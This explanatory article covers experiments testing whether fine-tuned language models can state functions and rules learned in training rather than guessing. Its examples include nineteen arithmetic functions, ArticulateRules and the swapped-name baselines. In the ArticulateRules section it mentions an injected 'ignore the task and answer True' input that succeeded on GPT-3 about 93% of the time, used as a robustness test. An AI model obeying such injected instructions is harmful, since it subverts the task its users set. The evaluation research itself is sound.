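# Separating genuine verbalization of learned functions from guessing and prior knowledge

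## What it takes to show that a model can state a function it has learned

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Researchers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning usually teaches a model a task, such as labeling reviews or predicting what a program will print. Sometimes the fine-tuned model can also write down the rule behind its examples, although no example stated the rule and nobody trained the model to state it. But learning the rule is only one of several possible causes of a correct statement.

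### The basic experiment

The experimenter picks a function and gives it a meaningless name. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) used random strings of six lowercase letters as names and tiny Python programs as training examples. One of these programs imports a function called `kwoats` and prints its value at −75, and the model has to produce the output, −19. Of the nineteen functions in that experiment, only division by four, rounded down, gives this value. But the model never sees the list of nineteen, so a single pair leaves many possibilities open, such as adding 56. The model has to combine many pairs, each from a separate training example. About 5,000 examples were relevant to any one question.

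After training, the experimenter asks the model what function `kwoats` computes, using a new prompt with no input-output pairs. A correct answer is a line of code that divides by four and rounds down. This hidden rule is the learned function, a term that covers any rule, value or mapping that the training examples imply but never state, such as the identity of a city or the bias of a coin.

Treutlein and colleagues call the ability under test inductive out-of-context reasoning. Their definition starts from a hidden state z. One procedure, φ_T, generates the training documents D from z, and another, φ_E, generates the test questions Q from the same z:

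D ~ φ_T(z),  Q ~ φ_E(z)

Here z is the assignment of functions to names, D is the set of small programs with their outputs, and Q includes questions such as "What function does `kwoats` compute?" The model trains on D and then answers Q. The reasoning is inductive because it draws on many observations, and out-of-context because none of those observations are in the context window, the text the model is given when it answers. Evans (2026) suggests in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* that some of this reasoning may happen during training, when the model finds a way to compress the data.

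The definition also has two conditions. First, the questions must differ in form from the training documents, which the experimenter can arrange. Second, the model must be able to do well on the questions only by learning z from the training data. The experimenter can't simply stipulate this second condition, because whether a model could have answered a given question without z is an empirical matter. Most of the disputes in this area are about whether it holds.

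In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li asks whether users could learn about a model's internals by questioning the model instead of running specialist tools on it. To gain knowledge this way, they would need to distinguish answers that reflect what the model learned from answers it would have given without that learning.

### Other routes to a correct answer

Experimenters put their questions in two forms. A free-form question leaves the model to answer in its own words or code. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers in the prompt, and the wrong ones are distractors. Depending on the form, a model that has not learned the function can still be right for any of these reasons:

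- Chance among the listed options: with five options, a blind pick is right 20% of the time.
- A popular answer: a model asked to name "City 50337" may say Paris simply because Paris is famous.
- A format leak, which is information about the answer's type, number or range that the question itself supplies: asking whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 times out of 100 gives away that the coin favours heads.
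- Partial knowledge: a model that has picked up only that the outputs are True or False can rule out every option that returns a number.
- Inference from examples in the prompt: if the prompt shows 3 going to 8 and 10 going to 15, the model can work out "add 5" on the spot.

A model can do well on multiple-choice questions about a function it only partly knows. Two of the nineteen arithmetic functions return True or False. A question about one of them might offer the correct definition and four distractors drawn at random from the other eighteen functions. A model that had learned only the output type would then choose correctly about 89% of the time, because the other True-or-False function would usually be absent from the list.

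Popular answers are harder to anticipate. They come from the model's prior, its tendency to give an answer before it has seen any training example that bears on it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports an extreme case from related work on whether models can detect tampering with their own processing. The experiments drew on 821 concepts and used steering vectors, fixed lists of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's internal activations to push it toward a concept. The model was asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". If the experimenter had happened to inject only "apple", those same guesses would have been counted as correct.

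The same experiment shows why a prior is hard to measure. Without any injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when told "Name a word" and 2.4% when told "Pick a random word", so the prior depends on the exact wording as well as on the model. On the injection prompt, also without injection, Lederman and Mahowald never found "apple" above 0.014%, so the unmodified model would have been a poor guide to the modified model's answers. Fine-tuning modifies a model differently, but it may also shift the popular answers.

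### Predicting, stating, and where the statement comes from

Reports of success tend to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. The model predicts the function's outputs, including outputs for inputs it never saw in training.
2. The model states the function correctly.
3. The statement comes from what training changed in the model.

Definitions of inductive out-of-context reasoning differ in how much they require. *Connecting the Dots* requires the model to use the hidden information on questions of a new form. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes it more loosely, as inferring common patterns from observations in the training data, so good prediction might be enough to qualify.

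A model can get better at applying a function while getting worse at stating it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The training used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. No training prompt mentioned a ban. The share of dishes for which the model left out all five ingredients rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal then asked the model to list any ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. The untrained model named an average of 0.48 of the five, compared with 0.16 after fine-tuning on sample recipes and 0.07 after training by reward.

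The drop may be weaker evidence about what the model knows than it seems. Training also suppressed the banned words where they belonged. When the question was what a professional chef would use, the share of answers with at least one of the five words fell from 93% to 36% and 14%. A model that hardly ever writes "butter" will do badly on any question whose answer is "butter". And when Agarwal asked a fine-tuned model which ingredients it would use, the answers matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, against 77.4% for a predictor based only on how often the model avoided each ingredient. So a model's failure to state a rule on one question does not show that it cannot express the rule on another.

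*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how to keep the claims apart, because it reports a separate number for each. The researchers invented 100 agents, each choosing between two items of the same kind, such as condos or refrigerators, that differed on five attributes. Five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, determined each agent's choices. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices without ever showing the models the weights.

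To measure prediction, they had the models make new choices and estimated from them which weights the models were using. These estimates correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. To measure stating, they asked for the weights in separate prompts, so that the models could not read them off their own choices. The reported weights correlated with the ones in use at 0.54 and 0.50, well below the correlations for choosing. They also put the same questions to the untrained models, whose answers correlated with the weights in use at only 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense about condos therefore explains very little of the result, largely because the weights were random. An agent was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so guessing the popular preference would not help.

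That is good evidence that the statements came from training, but it doesn't show how training produced them. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, point out that fine-tuning might install a behaviour and, separately, a correct description of it. Training on risky choices could make a model choose riskily and also make it write "I am risk-seeking", without the description depending on the mechanism behind the choices. Training would have produced the statement whether or not it depended on that mechanism. But a correct answer, even one that no untrained model would give, is not enough to show that the model bases its description on its own internal workings.

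Examining the weights helps with part of this, because it can tie the model's statement to a particular change inside the model. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that LoRA fine-tuning on several tasks of this kind had roughly the effect of adding a single steering vector, and that training such a vector directly could also produce correct descriptions.

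### What each comparison can rule out

Free-form questions are hard to answer correctly by chance. In a test of simple word rules, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) puts the chance score at 50% when the model chooses between two explanations and at 0% when it has to write one. But free-form questions don't control for the model's prior tendency to give popular answers, and the model may refuse to answer them. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid refusals and let the experimenter choose the alternatives to the right answer. Distractors as well known as the target make it less likely that the model picked the target for its popularity, and distractors with the same output type make it less likely that the model knew only that type.

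Ruling out the remaining alternative explanations requires a comparison score. An untrained-model baseline is the same model's score on the same questions before fine-tuning. It accounts for chance, format leaks and the original prior, since all three were present before fine-tuning. However, Treutlein and colleagues note that untrained models often decline to answer questions about unfamiliar names, which makes the baseline artificially low and exaggerates the fine-tuned model's improvement.

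For free-form questions they therefore used a swapped-name baseline, which measures how often the fine-tuned model gives the target answer when asked about a different hidden item. If the model says "add 14" for every name, it scores as well on the wrong names as on the right one, so it does not beat the baseline. This controls for answers that the model gives often regardless of the name, including any that fine-tuning made more common. The written definitions of the arithmetic functions had to beat this baseline. It does not control for partial knowledge, because a model that knows only which names return True or False will still offer a True-or-False function more often for the right name than for the others.

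A shuffled-data control is a second model, fine-tuned on the same material after the experimenter randomly breaks the link between inputs and outputs. It reveals side effects of training, such as a new tendency to answer in code or give a particular number, because the second model acquires them too but has no function to learn. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) applied a related idea to claims that models can report their own activations. When they shuffled the labels underlying the quantity the models had to predict, accuracy fell to nearly what a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

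An outside predictor predicts the model's answer or behaviour without access to its internal state. If it does as well as the model's own report, the report may rest on general knowledge or on cues in the question. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, showed twelve models the exact test items and asked them to predict their own behaviour. The predictions correlated with the behaviour at 0.24, compared with 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead. General knowledge of AI assistants is some guide to the conduct tested there, such as caving in to pushback, but it should be much less of a guide to what `kwoats` means.

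Inferring the function from examples in the prompt is the simplest problem to fix. Researchers can leave the examples out, or blank out their answers if the question needs the examples for context.

None of these comparisons rules out a lucky training run. Each complete fine-tuning run has its own random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other random choices, so two runs on the same function can end with different answers. Treutlein and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment ten times with fresh names and data, so that the result would not depend on one lucky choice of name. How strongly a correct statement then supports the claim that the model learned the function depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement if the model learned the function divided by its probability if it did not.

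## Word-pattern rules: choosing an explanation and writing one

ArticulateRules is a dataset for asking a model about the same rule in both multiple-choice and free-form questions. Sherburn and colleagues finished most of the work on it by June 2023, so its scores come from GPT-3 and an early GPT-4 and don't indicate how well current models would do. It is still worth studying because the form of the question changed the result so much.

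Each problem is a list of short inputs labeled True or False. An input is five lowercase words or digits, such as "bird lizard elephant quokka sparrow", and its label depends on a simple rule, such as whether it contains the word "lizard". Most of the 29 kinds of rule have a blank for a word that changes from problem to problem, so "contains the word W" might use "lizard" in one problem and "design" in the next.

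After reading the examples, the model labels a new input, chooses between two explanations, or writes an explanation. The two explanations might be "The input contains the word 'lizard'" and "The input starts with the word 'lizard'", and only one fits all the examples.

### Checking which rule the model follows

To grade an explanation, the experimenter needs to know which rule the model is using, and ordinary inputs aren't enough to determine it. A model that answers True whenever it sees "dog" might or might not also accept "DOG". To test for such differences, Sherburn and colleagues altered the inputs in 15 ways. Some alterations replace the key word with a synonym, translate it ("cat" to "gato"), misspell it or insert spaces. Others add words, move the key word or apply Markdown formatting. One replaces the whole input with an instruction to ignore the task and answer True, which worked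 on GPT-3 about 93% of the time before fine-tuning.

Even perfect labels on altered inputs would not prove that the model uses the intended rule. It could be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that no test includes. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises a similar worry that models that sort objects may approximate the right labels with some complex function that has no logical form. Sherburn and colleagues settled for a behavioural standard, counting an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes the model's labels on a wide range of new inputs, both ordinary and altered.

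### GPT-4 and GPT-3 without fine-tuning

The first experiment involved no fine-tuning. The prompt contained 64 labeled examples, half of them altered. Sherburn and colleagues tested each of five models' explanations on the three kinds of rule for which that model labeled ordinary inputs best, with 32 problems for each kind.

GPT-4 labeled every ordinary input correctly and 93% of the altered ones. It chose the right explanation 100% of the time but wrote a correct one only 72% of the time. The largest GPT-3 labeled nearly as well (99% and 90%), but it chose the right explanation 45% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and wrote a correct one 7% of the time (seven out of 96). Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, wrote one correct explanation, and the two smallest wrote none.

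GPT-4 therefore had a substantial weakness that its multiple-choice score didn't show. For GPT-3, the free-form test was more sensitive, because seven correct sentences are hard to produce by blind guessing. But GPT-3 could have done better than blind guessing by always answering "the input contains the word X", where X was the word it saw most often. That answer would be right on many of the "contains the word W" problems.

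Comparisons between the models are also rough because each model had its own best three rules. GPT-4 had been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning), while these GPT-3 models had not. Sherburn and colleagues think this difference explains some but not all of GPT-4's lead, because GPT-3 also did badly after fine-tuning.

### GPT-3 after fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored above 90% at labeling ordinary inputs for only 5 of the 29 kinds of rule. Training on 300 examples raised this to 20. Sherburn and colleagues kept 10 of those and trained the model on 500 more examples that included altered inputs. The model then scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered inputs for all 10.

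The model did not write a correct explanation for any of the rules. Its multiple-choice scores averaged 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Sherburn and colleagues then trained it further on correct explanations, separately for each form of question, and tested it on kinds of rule left out of this training. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Rule | Labels altered inputs | Chooses the explanation | Chooses it after training on explanations | Writes it after training on explanations |
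| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains W and W′ | 93.3 | 83.7 | 94.6 | 0 |
| Contains W and W′ in sorted order | 96.7 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 40 |
| Contains W at least k times | 96.7 | 77.3 | 97.0 | 0 |
| Contains W and a digit | 96.7 | 68.2 | 76.0 | 15 |
| Repeats W and contains W′ | 96.7 | 64.5 | 85.8 | 0 |
| Contains W | 100 | 59.7 | 95.2 | 5 |
| Ends with W | 92.3 | 44.2 | 57.2 | 0 |
| Starts with W | 100 | 32.4 | 74.1 | 0 |
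| Does not contain W | 100 | 16.5 | 91.7 | 0 |
| Does not start with W | 100 | 8.3 | 72.9 | 0 |

Before the training on explanations, six of the ten multiple-choice scores are above 50%. Sherburn and colleagues report six in their results section but count only five rules as above chance in their introduction. They probably left out "contains W", which scored 59.7% with a standard error of 4.4 points, so a strict enough test would exclude it.

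Some scores are far below chance. The model scored 8% on "does not start with W", where choosing at random would give about 50%, so it systematically preferred the wrong option even though it labeled every test input for that rule correctly. All four rules that it applied perfectly to altered inputs are in the bottom half of the table. The rules in the top half all have longer descriptions, with a second condition or a count. A habit of picking the more elaborate option would produce roughly this ordering, whatever the model had learned about the rules. This explanation is speculative, since it depends on which wrong options the model saw, but it is a reason not to treat the 84% at the top as evidence of knowledge, because the 8% clearly reflects something else.

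Training on correct explanations made the model much better at choosing an explanation but hardly any better at writing one. The average multiple-choice score rose to 79%, while free-form accuracy stayed at 0% for seven of the ten rules. Which rules were easy also differed between the two tests. After training, the model chose the right explanation for "does not contain W" 92% of the time but never wrote it. For the sorted-order rule, it chose at chance level but wrote a correct explanation 40% of the time.

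Many of the model's wrong explanations were partly right. For the rule "contains the word 'broke'", it wrote that "broke" was in position 4 and not capitalised. It had often found the relevant word but not the condition attached to it, and a score of 0% doesn't reflect this. Two of the six sample answers that Sherburn and colleagues print wrongly include the phrase "in alphabetical order", which the model had probably picked up from explanations of the sorted-order rule. Training on explanations can evidently lead a model to repeat common phrases from them where they don't apply.

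It's also not certain that the model had learned all ten rules as intended. To estimate how accurate it would be on new alterations, Sherburn and colleagues repeated the training with one type of alteration left out, then tested on that type. Accuracy stayed above 90% for all ten rules when the missing type was the injected instruction, but for only six when it was inserted spaces and three when it was Markdown. They had suggested 90% on unseen alterations as a reasonable standard. Still, imperfect learning doesn't account for the model's wrong explanations. They read hundreds of the explanations and found that the wrong ones contradicted the examples in the prompt, and that none described a different rule that the model was actually following.

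Newer models have gained more from training to explain themselves. Plunkett and colleagues found that such training made models report their decision weights more accurately. The improvement carried over to decisions the models had not learned through fine-tuning.

### Ways to choose correctly without knowing the rule

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by elimination. If it was trained on explanations of nine kinds of rule and tested on a tenth, it could recognise the wrong option as one of the nine, see that it doesn't fit the examples, and choose the other option without understanding it. Sherburn and colleagues partly prevented this by holding out two kinds of rule at a time, so that the wrong option could be as unfamiliar as the right one. Elimination still works when the wrong option is one of the eight kinds used in training. For the free-form test, they held out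 one kind at a time because there were no options to eliminate.

A model could also take a shortcut by picking the option that looks more like the inputs, without checking either rule against the labels. For example, one of their questions offers "The input repeats the word 'connect'" and "The input contains the word 'connect' or 'company'". If the inputs in the prompt are full of "connect" and "company" hardly appears, the first option looks more like them. This shortcut is much less useful when both options contain the same word, as with "contains 'lizard'" and "starts with 'lizard'".

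Free-form questions avoid both problems, but a model might still write the correct rule only because it is the most likely continuation of the text. Sherburn and colleagues therefore say a high score is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model can explain its own processing.

"Necessary" may be too strong for a single test of this kind. GPT-3 could have had the information in a form it did not use when writing. Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may have added little more than a simple classifier that turns the model's final activations into a label, and that the model would have no way to describe this classifier.

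### Grading written explanations

Thousands of free-form answers are too many to grade by hand, so Sherburn and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each answer meant the same as the true rule. Its judgments matched human ones on about 95% of the 78 answers they checked. An error rate of one in twenty has little effect when scores are high but matters when they are close to zero. Grading error could account for all of the 5% for "contains W" in the table, but not for all of the 40% for the sorted-order rule.

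A grader can also be accurate and still compare the answer with the wrong thing. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 puzzles in which a few examples show how to transform a coloured grid. The models had to produce the transformed grid and state the rule. The researchers sorted the rules by hand, with a separate category for unintended rules that fit the examples. In one puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often and return the second smallest of them, which happened to give the correct output.

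A grader that compared that statement only with the intended rule would mark Claude wrong, even though the statement may well have described accurately what Claude did. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the output grid matched the rule the model had stated, whether or not the grid was correct. Grading a stated rule against the model's own outputs measures whether the model describes itself accurately, which is separate from whether it found the intended rule. Sherburn and colleagues allowed for this distinction by accepting any rule that fit the model's labels, but it never mattered in their data.

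### Examples left in the prompt

In ArticulateRules the labeled examples stay in the prompt when the model has to explain the rule. Even the fine-tuned GPT-3 had 32 of them in front of it. Since the key word changes from problem to problem, fine-tuning could not have taught the model that the current rule concerns "lizard". It could only have taught it how to find and apply rules of that kind. A correct explanation would therefore have been no evidence of inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model could have worked out the rule on the spot, as a person would. (Sherburn and colleagues found that 16 examples were enough for a person to identify any of the rules.)

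The failures are more informative because GPT-3 had all the evidence available and still could not write the rule, so it was not failing to recall something from training. Other models show a similar gap between using examples and stating the rule behind them. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and two Llama 2 models five input-output pairs from a function such as 20x − 13. A model's ability to predict new outputs was generally unrelated to its ability to propose the function. GPT-4-turbo predicted 30% of outputs correctly from the pairs, but 96% when the prompt included the function.

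### Successors on models of 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments use harder tasks. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses a text game in which, for example, a guardian's class and role determine which weapon will defeat it. The model reads accounts of earlier fights, plays the game, and separately describes the hidden rule. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. People beat the strongest model by 30% on stating the rule and by 13% on playing efficiently, though only seven people took part. Models that stated rules better also tended to play better, with a rank correlation of 0.54, but some, especially Gemini, played fairly well even though they could barely state the rule.

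Zheng and colleagues also tested for shortcuts while keeping examples in the prompt. They worked out the minimum set of examples that determines the rule, then gave two of the models fewer examples than that, exactly that set, or twice as many. On several tasks, performance rose until the examples were sufficient and then levelled off, as expected if the models were inferring the rule. On one task, performance peaked before the examples were sufficient. It tracked the success rate of a player who picks at random among the weapons already seen, so the models were probably copying.

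*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (Ryd et al., 2026) comes closer to the out-of-context case. Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on several tasks, then asked the models for the rules in a separate prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. One task was a two-player game on a 4×4 board, invented for the experiment, where a piece can capture only from certain squares. Both models learned to play the game, but neither could state its rules. Llama made up incorrect rules, and gpt-oss-20b continued to answer that it didn't know the game.

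Both models could usually state the rule for a much simpler task, putting numbers in increasing order. But Ryd and colleagues suspect that this was mostly guessing, because increasing order is the obvious rule for sorting a list. They had direct evidence of such guessing from another task, in which the model had to look up two numbers in a table, add them, and look up the sum in a second table. The prompt never mentioned addition, and the fine-tuned model often described it correctly. However, the model had guessed addition about as often before fine-tuning, so they replaced it with subtraction, which is a less obvious guess.

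Their negative results also have a limitation, because the models learned the tasks very narrowly. A model that could sort a list did notably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted list. A model with such narrow knowledge may fail to state a rule because it never learned the rule in a general form.

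## Nineteen arithmetic functions: written definitions against swapped names

In the Functions experiment, the model has to define a function given only its name, with no examples in the prompt. In ArticulateRules, GPT-3 could have worked out each rule from the labeled inputs in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues ran the Functions experiment on GPT-3.5 and left out GPT-4 to save money, so the scores are for an old model.

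### Training prompts and the free-form question

The `kwoats` program is a typical training prompt:

```
from functions import kwoats, adarnq
out = kwoats(-75)
print(out)
```

The model has to answer −19. The inputs are whole numbers from −99 to 98, and the layout of the code varies from prompt to prompt. In both training and testing, the same instruction tells the model to act as a Python interpreter and return the exact output of the code.

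Eight of the nineteen functions also appeared in longer calculations:

| What the model trained on | Functions |
| --- | --- |
| Single outputs only | x, x + 5, x − 1, −x, 3x, x/3 rounded down, x mod 2, "x is at least 3", "x is even", 1.5x, 1.75x |
| Single outputs, sums and compositions | x + 14, x − 11, 4x, x/4 rounded down, x mod 3, 3x + 2, −5x + 3, the larger of x and −2 |

(The expression x mod 2 means the remainder after dividing x by 2.) The longer prompts add a number to a function's output, add or subtract the outputs of two functions, or feed one function's output into another. In one example, the task is to add 17 to the value of `okzfyc` at −46. The answer is −40, which is consistent with `okzfyc` subtracting 11.

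Each training run used 96,000 examples, about half of them single outputs. That is roughly 2,500 single outputs per function, or 13 for every combination of function and input. The model could therefore have predicted outputs in the training range by memorizing a table of 198 entries for each function. Treutlein and colleagues also tested it on inputs up to 199 and down to −199, where such a table would not help.

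Each of the ten training runs used new random names. Every name was three tokens long (tokens are the chunks in which a model reads text), to reduce the effect of differences in how the model splits up names.

After training, the model receives a free-form prompt that imports one function and includes a question such as "What function does gtipfi compute?" The prompt instructs it to answer with a lambda expression, Python's notation for a single-line function. The correct answer for `gtipfi` is `lambda n: 3 * n + 2`. Treutlein and colleagues graded answers by running them on a range of inputs, so `lambda n: n + n + n + 2` would also count. This avoids the errors a model would make as grader. They sampled five answers to each prompt and estimated the probability of a correct definition from the share that were correct.

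### How the swapped-name baseline works

The untrained GPT-3.5 often refuses free-form questions about unfamiliar names, and training on 96,000 pieces of code could easily make refusals rarer. A fine-tuned model that answered `lambda x: x + 14` for every name would be right about one of the nineteen functions. It would beat an untrained model that always refused, even though it had learned nothing about any particular name.

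The swapped-name baseline measures this kind of habit in the fine-tuned model. For the function x + 14, the experimenter asks the model about other names and averages how often it still answers `x + 14`. The overall baseline is the average of these results across all the functions.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose there were only three functions, and the model answered as follows (in percent):

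| Asked about the name of | Answers x + 14 | Answers x − 1 | Answers 3x | Answers something else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + 14 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| x − 1 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 3x | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

The model scores 60% on x + 14, the highest of the three, but it also gives that answer 30% of the time for each of the other names. The baseline, which is the average of the whole column, is 40% for x + 14 and 20% for x − 1 and 3x. All three scores are 20 points above their baselines, so the score on x + 14 is higher because the model gives that answer more often in general.

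With nineteen functions, let p(f | g) be the probability that the model writes the definition of f when asked about the name of g. The average baseline B is then

B = (1/19) Σ_f [(1/19) Σ_g p(f | g)] = (1/19) × [(1/19) Σ_g Σ_f p(f | g)]

The second form adds up the same numbers row by row. For each name g, Σ_f p(f | g) is the probability that the model gives one of the nineteen definitions, right or wrong. If the model always gives one of them, this sum is 1 for every name, and B is 1/19, or about 5.3%. If it does so only a fraction r of the time, B falls to r/19. In the invented example, r is 80% and the average baseline is 80% divided by three.

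Irrelevant answers can greatly lower the baseline. In the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one of the researchers posted 21 answers that a fine-tuned model gave when asked to define 1.75x. Three were blank, one was the number 2.25, and three multiplied the input by 3.5. Only one, `lambda x: x * 1.5`, matched any of the nineteen functions, and it was the wrong one. If the model answered like this for every name, the average baseline would be about 0.25%, and a model that was right 1% of the time would beat it. A score above the baseline therefore shows that the name affects the answer, but the effect may be tiny, so the absolute score matters too.

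The value 1/19 comes from including each function's own name in the average, whereas Treutlein and colleagues describe sampling answers to the other names. Leaving out the function's own name changes the average baseline to (r − a)/18, where a is the average accuracy. For a model that always gives one of the nineteen definitions and is right half the time, that is 2.8%. If the model ignores the name, a is r/19 and both versions of the baseline equal r/19. The baseline is supposed to detect this case, so the choice of version does little harm.

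### Which functions the model could define

GPT-3.5 wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions. It did much worse on the two affine functions, 3x + 2 and −5x + 3, which multiply the input and then add a constant. Both were in the group that received extra training, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain the difference. Part of the difficulty may be that defining an affine function requires getting two numbers right instead of one. The post announcing the research lists 3x + 2 among the functions the model could define, so the model presumably defined that one correctly some of the time.

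The results for two very similar functions are harder to explain. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, although it had trained only on single outputs for both functions. Treutlein and colleagues offer three possible explanations.

The first is that the model learned the operation but could not state the constant. When asked about x + 5, it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. Grading by running the code gives these answers no credit. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which studies how models infer concepts from examples in the prompt, breaks the target concept into components and checks whether the model recovered each one. Similar scoring would give x + 2 credit for the addition but not for the constant.

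Treutlein and colleagues don't know why the constant would be a problem for x + 5 and not for x − 1. They mention GPT-3.5's pretraining text, the way it splits numbers into tokens, and the other functions in the same training run. The possible role of pretraining text suggests that popular answers might account for part of the 65%. Programs often use `n - 1`, for example to find the last item in a list. A model that had learned only that a function subtracts a small number would probably answer x − 1 and be right. The corresponding answer for a function that adds a small number is x + 1, which is wrong for x + 5 and is one of the wrong answers GPT-3.5 gave.

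The swapped-name baseline wouldn't reveal such a guess, because most of the other names belong to functions that don't subtract anything. A more informative measure would be how often the model answers x − 1 when asked about x − 11, the only other subtraction in the set. If it often did, the 65% would be much weaker evidence that it had learned the number 1.

Their second explanation is that some names confuse the model. It sometimes replied with a string like `<function pyalvt at 0x1055e2588>`, and they suggest that names beginning with "py" may lead it to misinterpret the task. The reply is fairly sensible, since the fixed instruction tells the model to behave like a Python interpreter, and Python displays such a string when a program prints a function instead of calling it.

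But names beginning with "py" can't explain much. If the letters are random, only about one name in 676 starts that way, and the ten training runs used 190 names. The model also gave this kind of reply for `xftybj`, in six of the 21 answers about 1.75x. It seems more likely that the interpreter instruction sometimes overrides the question, whatever the name. That would lower the score even if the model had learned the function.

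The third explanation is noise. Each function had one name per training run, so its score is an average over ten names, and a name that fails completely lowers it by ten points. Small differences between functions therefore mean little. The gap between x − 1 and x + 5 is harder to attribute to noise, because an average of 65% over ten runs requires some correct answers in at least seven of them, not just a few lucky runs. Still, Treutlein and colleagues warn that another set of runs or a slightly different setup might change the results for individual functions.

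How well the model learned to predict outputs also explains little of this variation. Across runs and functions, correct definitions correlated only weakly (0.16) with accurate predictions outside the training range.

### Recognizing, inverting and combining the functions

The multiple-choice questions offered five options in random order, with distractors drawn from the other functions. One version listed lambda expressions, another listed descriptions such as "Adds 14 to the input", and a third asked only for the class of function, such as addition or subtraction. For a function like x + 5, a model that had learned the operation but not the constant could still answer the third version correctly.

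For these questions, the swapped-name baseline counts only prompts about another function that include the target as a wrong option. A model guessing at random would pick the target in 20% of them. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on all three versions, though knowing only the type of output helps with the first two.

Treutlein and colleagues also tested the reverse, giving GPT-3.5 a definition and asking which of five names it belonged to. The model could often choose the right one. It could also identify whether a function returned whole numbers, decimals or True/False values. They asked about the three types equally often so that a model couldn't do well by always answering "whole numbers".

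In the inversion test, the model is given an output and has to supply an input that would produce it. If `qwyxbb(n)` is −76 and the function is x − 1, the answer is −75. Any input that works counts as correct, so the difficulty depends on the function. For x mod 2, half of all whole numbers are right, whereas for x − 1 only one is. Comparing inversion scores between functions is therefore risky.

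GPT-3.5 could invert functions even though it was never trained to invert them. Earlier research had found a "Reversal Curse", in which models that learn a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. A model that had only memorized pairs of inputs and outputs might have the same problem. Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why GPT-3.5 succeeded: the functions are simple rules instead of arbitrary pairings, and the model had already learned to invert rules like these in its original training. If the second reason is right, the model must have learned the function in a form it can use, even when it doesn't write a correct definition.

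GPT-3.5 was much less able to combine functions. Treutlein and colleagues tested this on nine of the eleven functions that the model had seen only as single outputs, leaving out the two that return True or False. The model exceeded the baseline by 6% on composition and by 20% on addition and subtraction. Unlike the earlier baseline, this one measures how often the model's answer matches the correct answer for some other input, which for x mod 2 would be about half the time.

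Treutlein and colleagues call the ability weak but statistically significant. They had made the test easier by restricting the inputs to between −15 and 14 and by training the model on the same kinds of calculation with eight other functions. The model had not practised the form of any other question in the Functions experiment, but they made an exception here because the task was too hard otherwise. Composition may be harder than addition because the model has to work out the first function's output before applying the second, all without writing anything down.

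### Functions with large constants

Functions like x − 1 and 3x appear many times in GPT-3.5's training data, often with their outputs, so the model might only recognize functions that are common in that data. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues repeated the experiment with twenty additions and subtractions, such as x + 44, x − 551 and x + 883, with constants drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000. GPT-3.5 could still write definitions and invert functions, even for x + 883.

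This run is also better evidence against memorization. Treutlein and colleagues widened the range of inputs to between −1,999 and 1,998, partly so that the outputs of different functions would overlap more. Twenty functions and 3,998 inputs make about 80,000 possible pairs, but only about 48,000 examples showed a single output. Each pair therefore appeared 0.6 times on average, compared with 13 times in the main experiment. More than half of the pairs never appeared as single outputs, so a memorized table would have had many gaps.

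A correct definition of x + 883 is thus unlikely to come from familiarity with that function or a lucky guess at the constant. But all twenty functions have the same form, so the task only required finding one number for each name, not working out whether a function multiplies, rounds or compares. Fourteen of the functions, including x + 883, also appeared in sums and compositions, while the other six appeared only with single outputs.

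GPT-3.5 could state the 883 in x + 883 after one set of training runs but not the 5 in x + 5 after another. This is odd, because 5 should have been easier to state if familiarity were the main factor. The mix of functions may matter. When every function is an addition or subtraction, only the constant distinguishes one name from another, so training may push the model harder to represent it precisely. But the experiments also differed in their inputs and in the extra training for x + 883, so they can't settle whether the mix explains the result.

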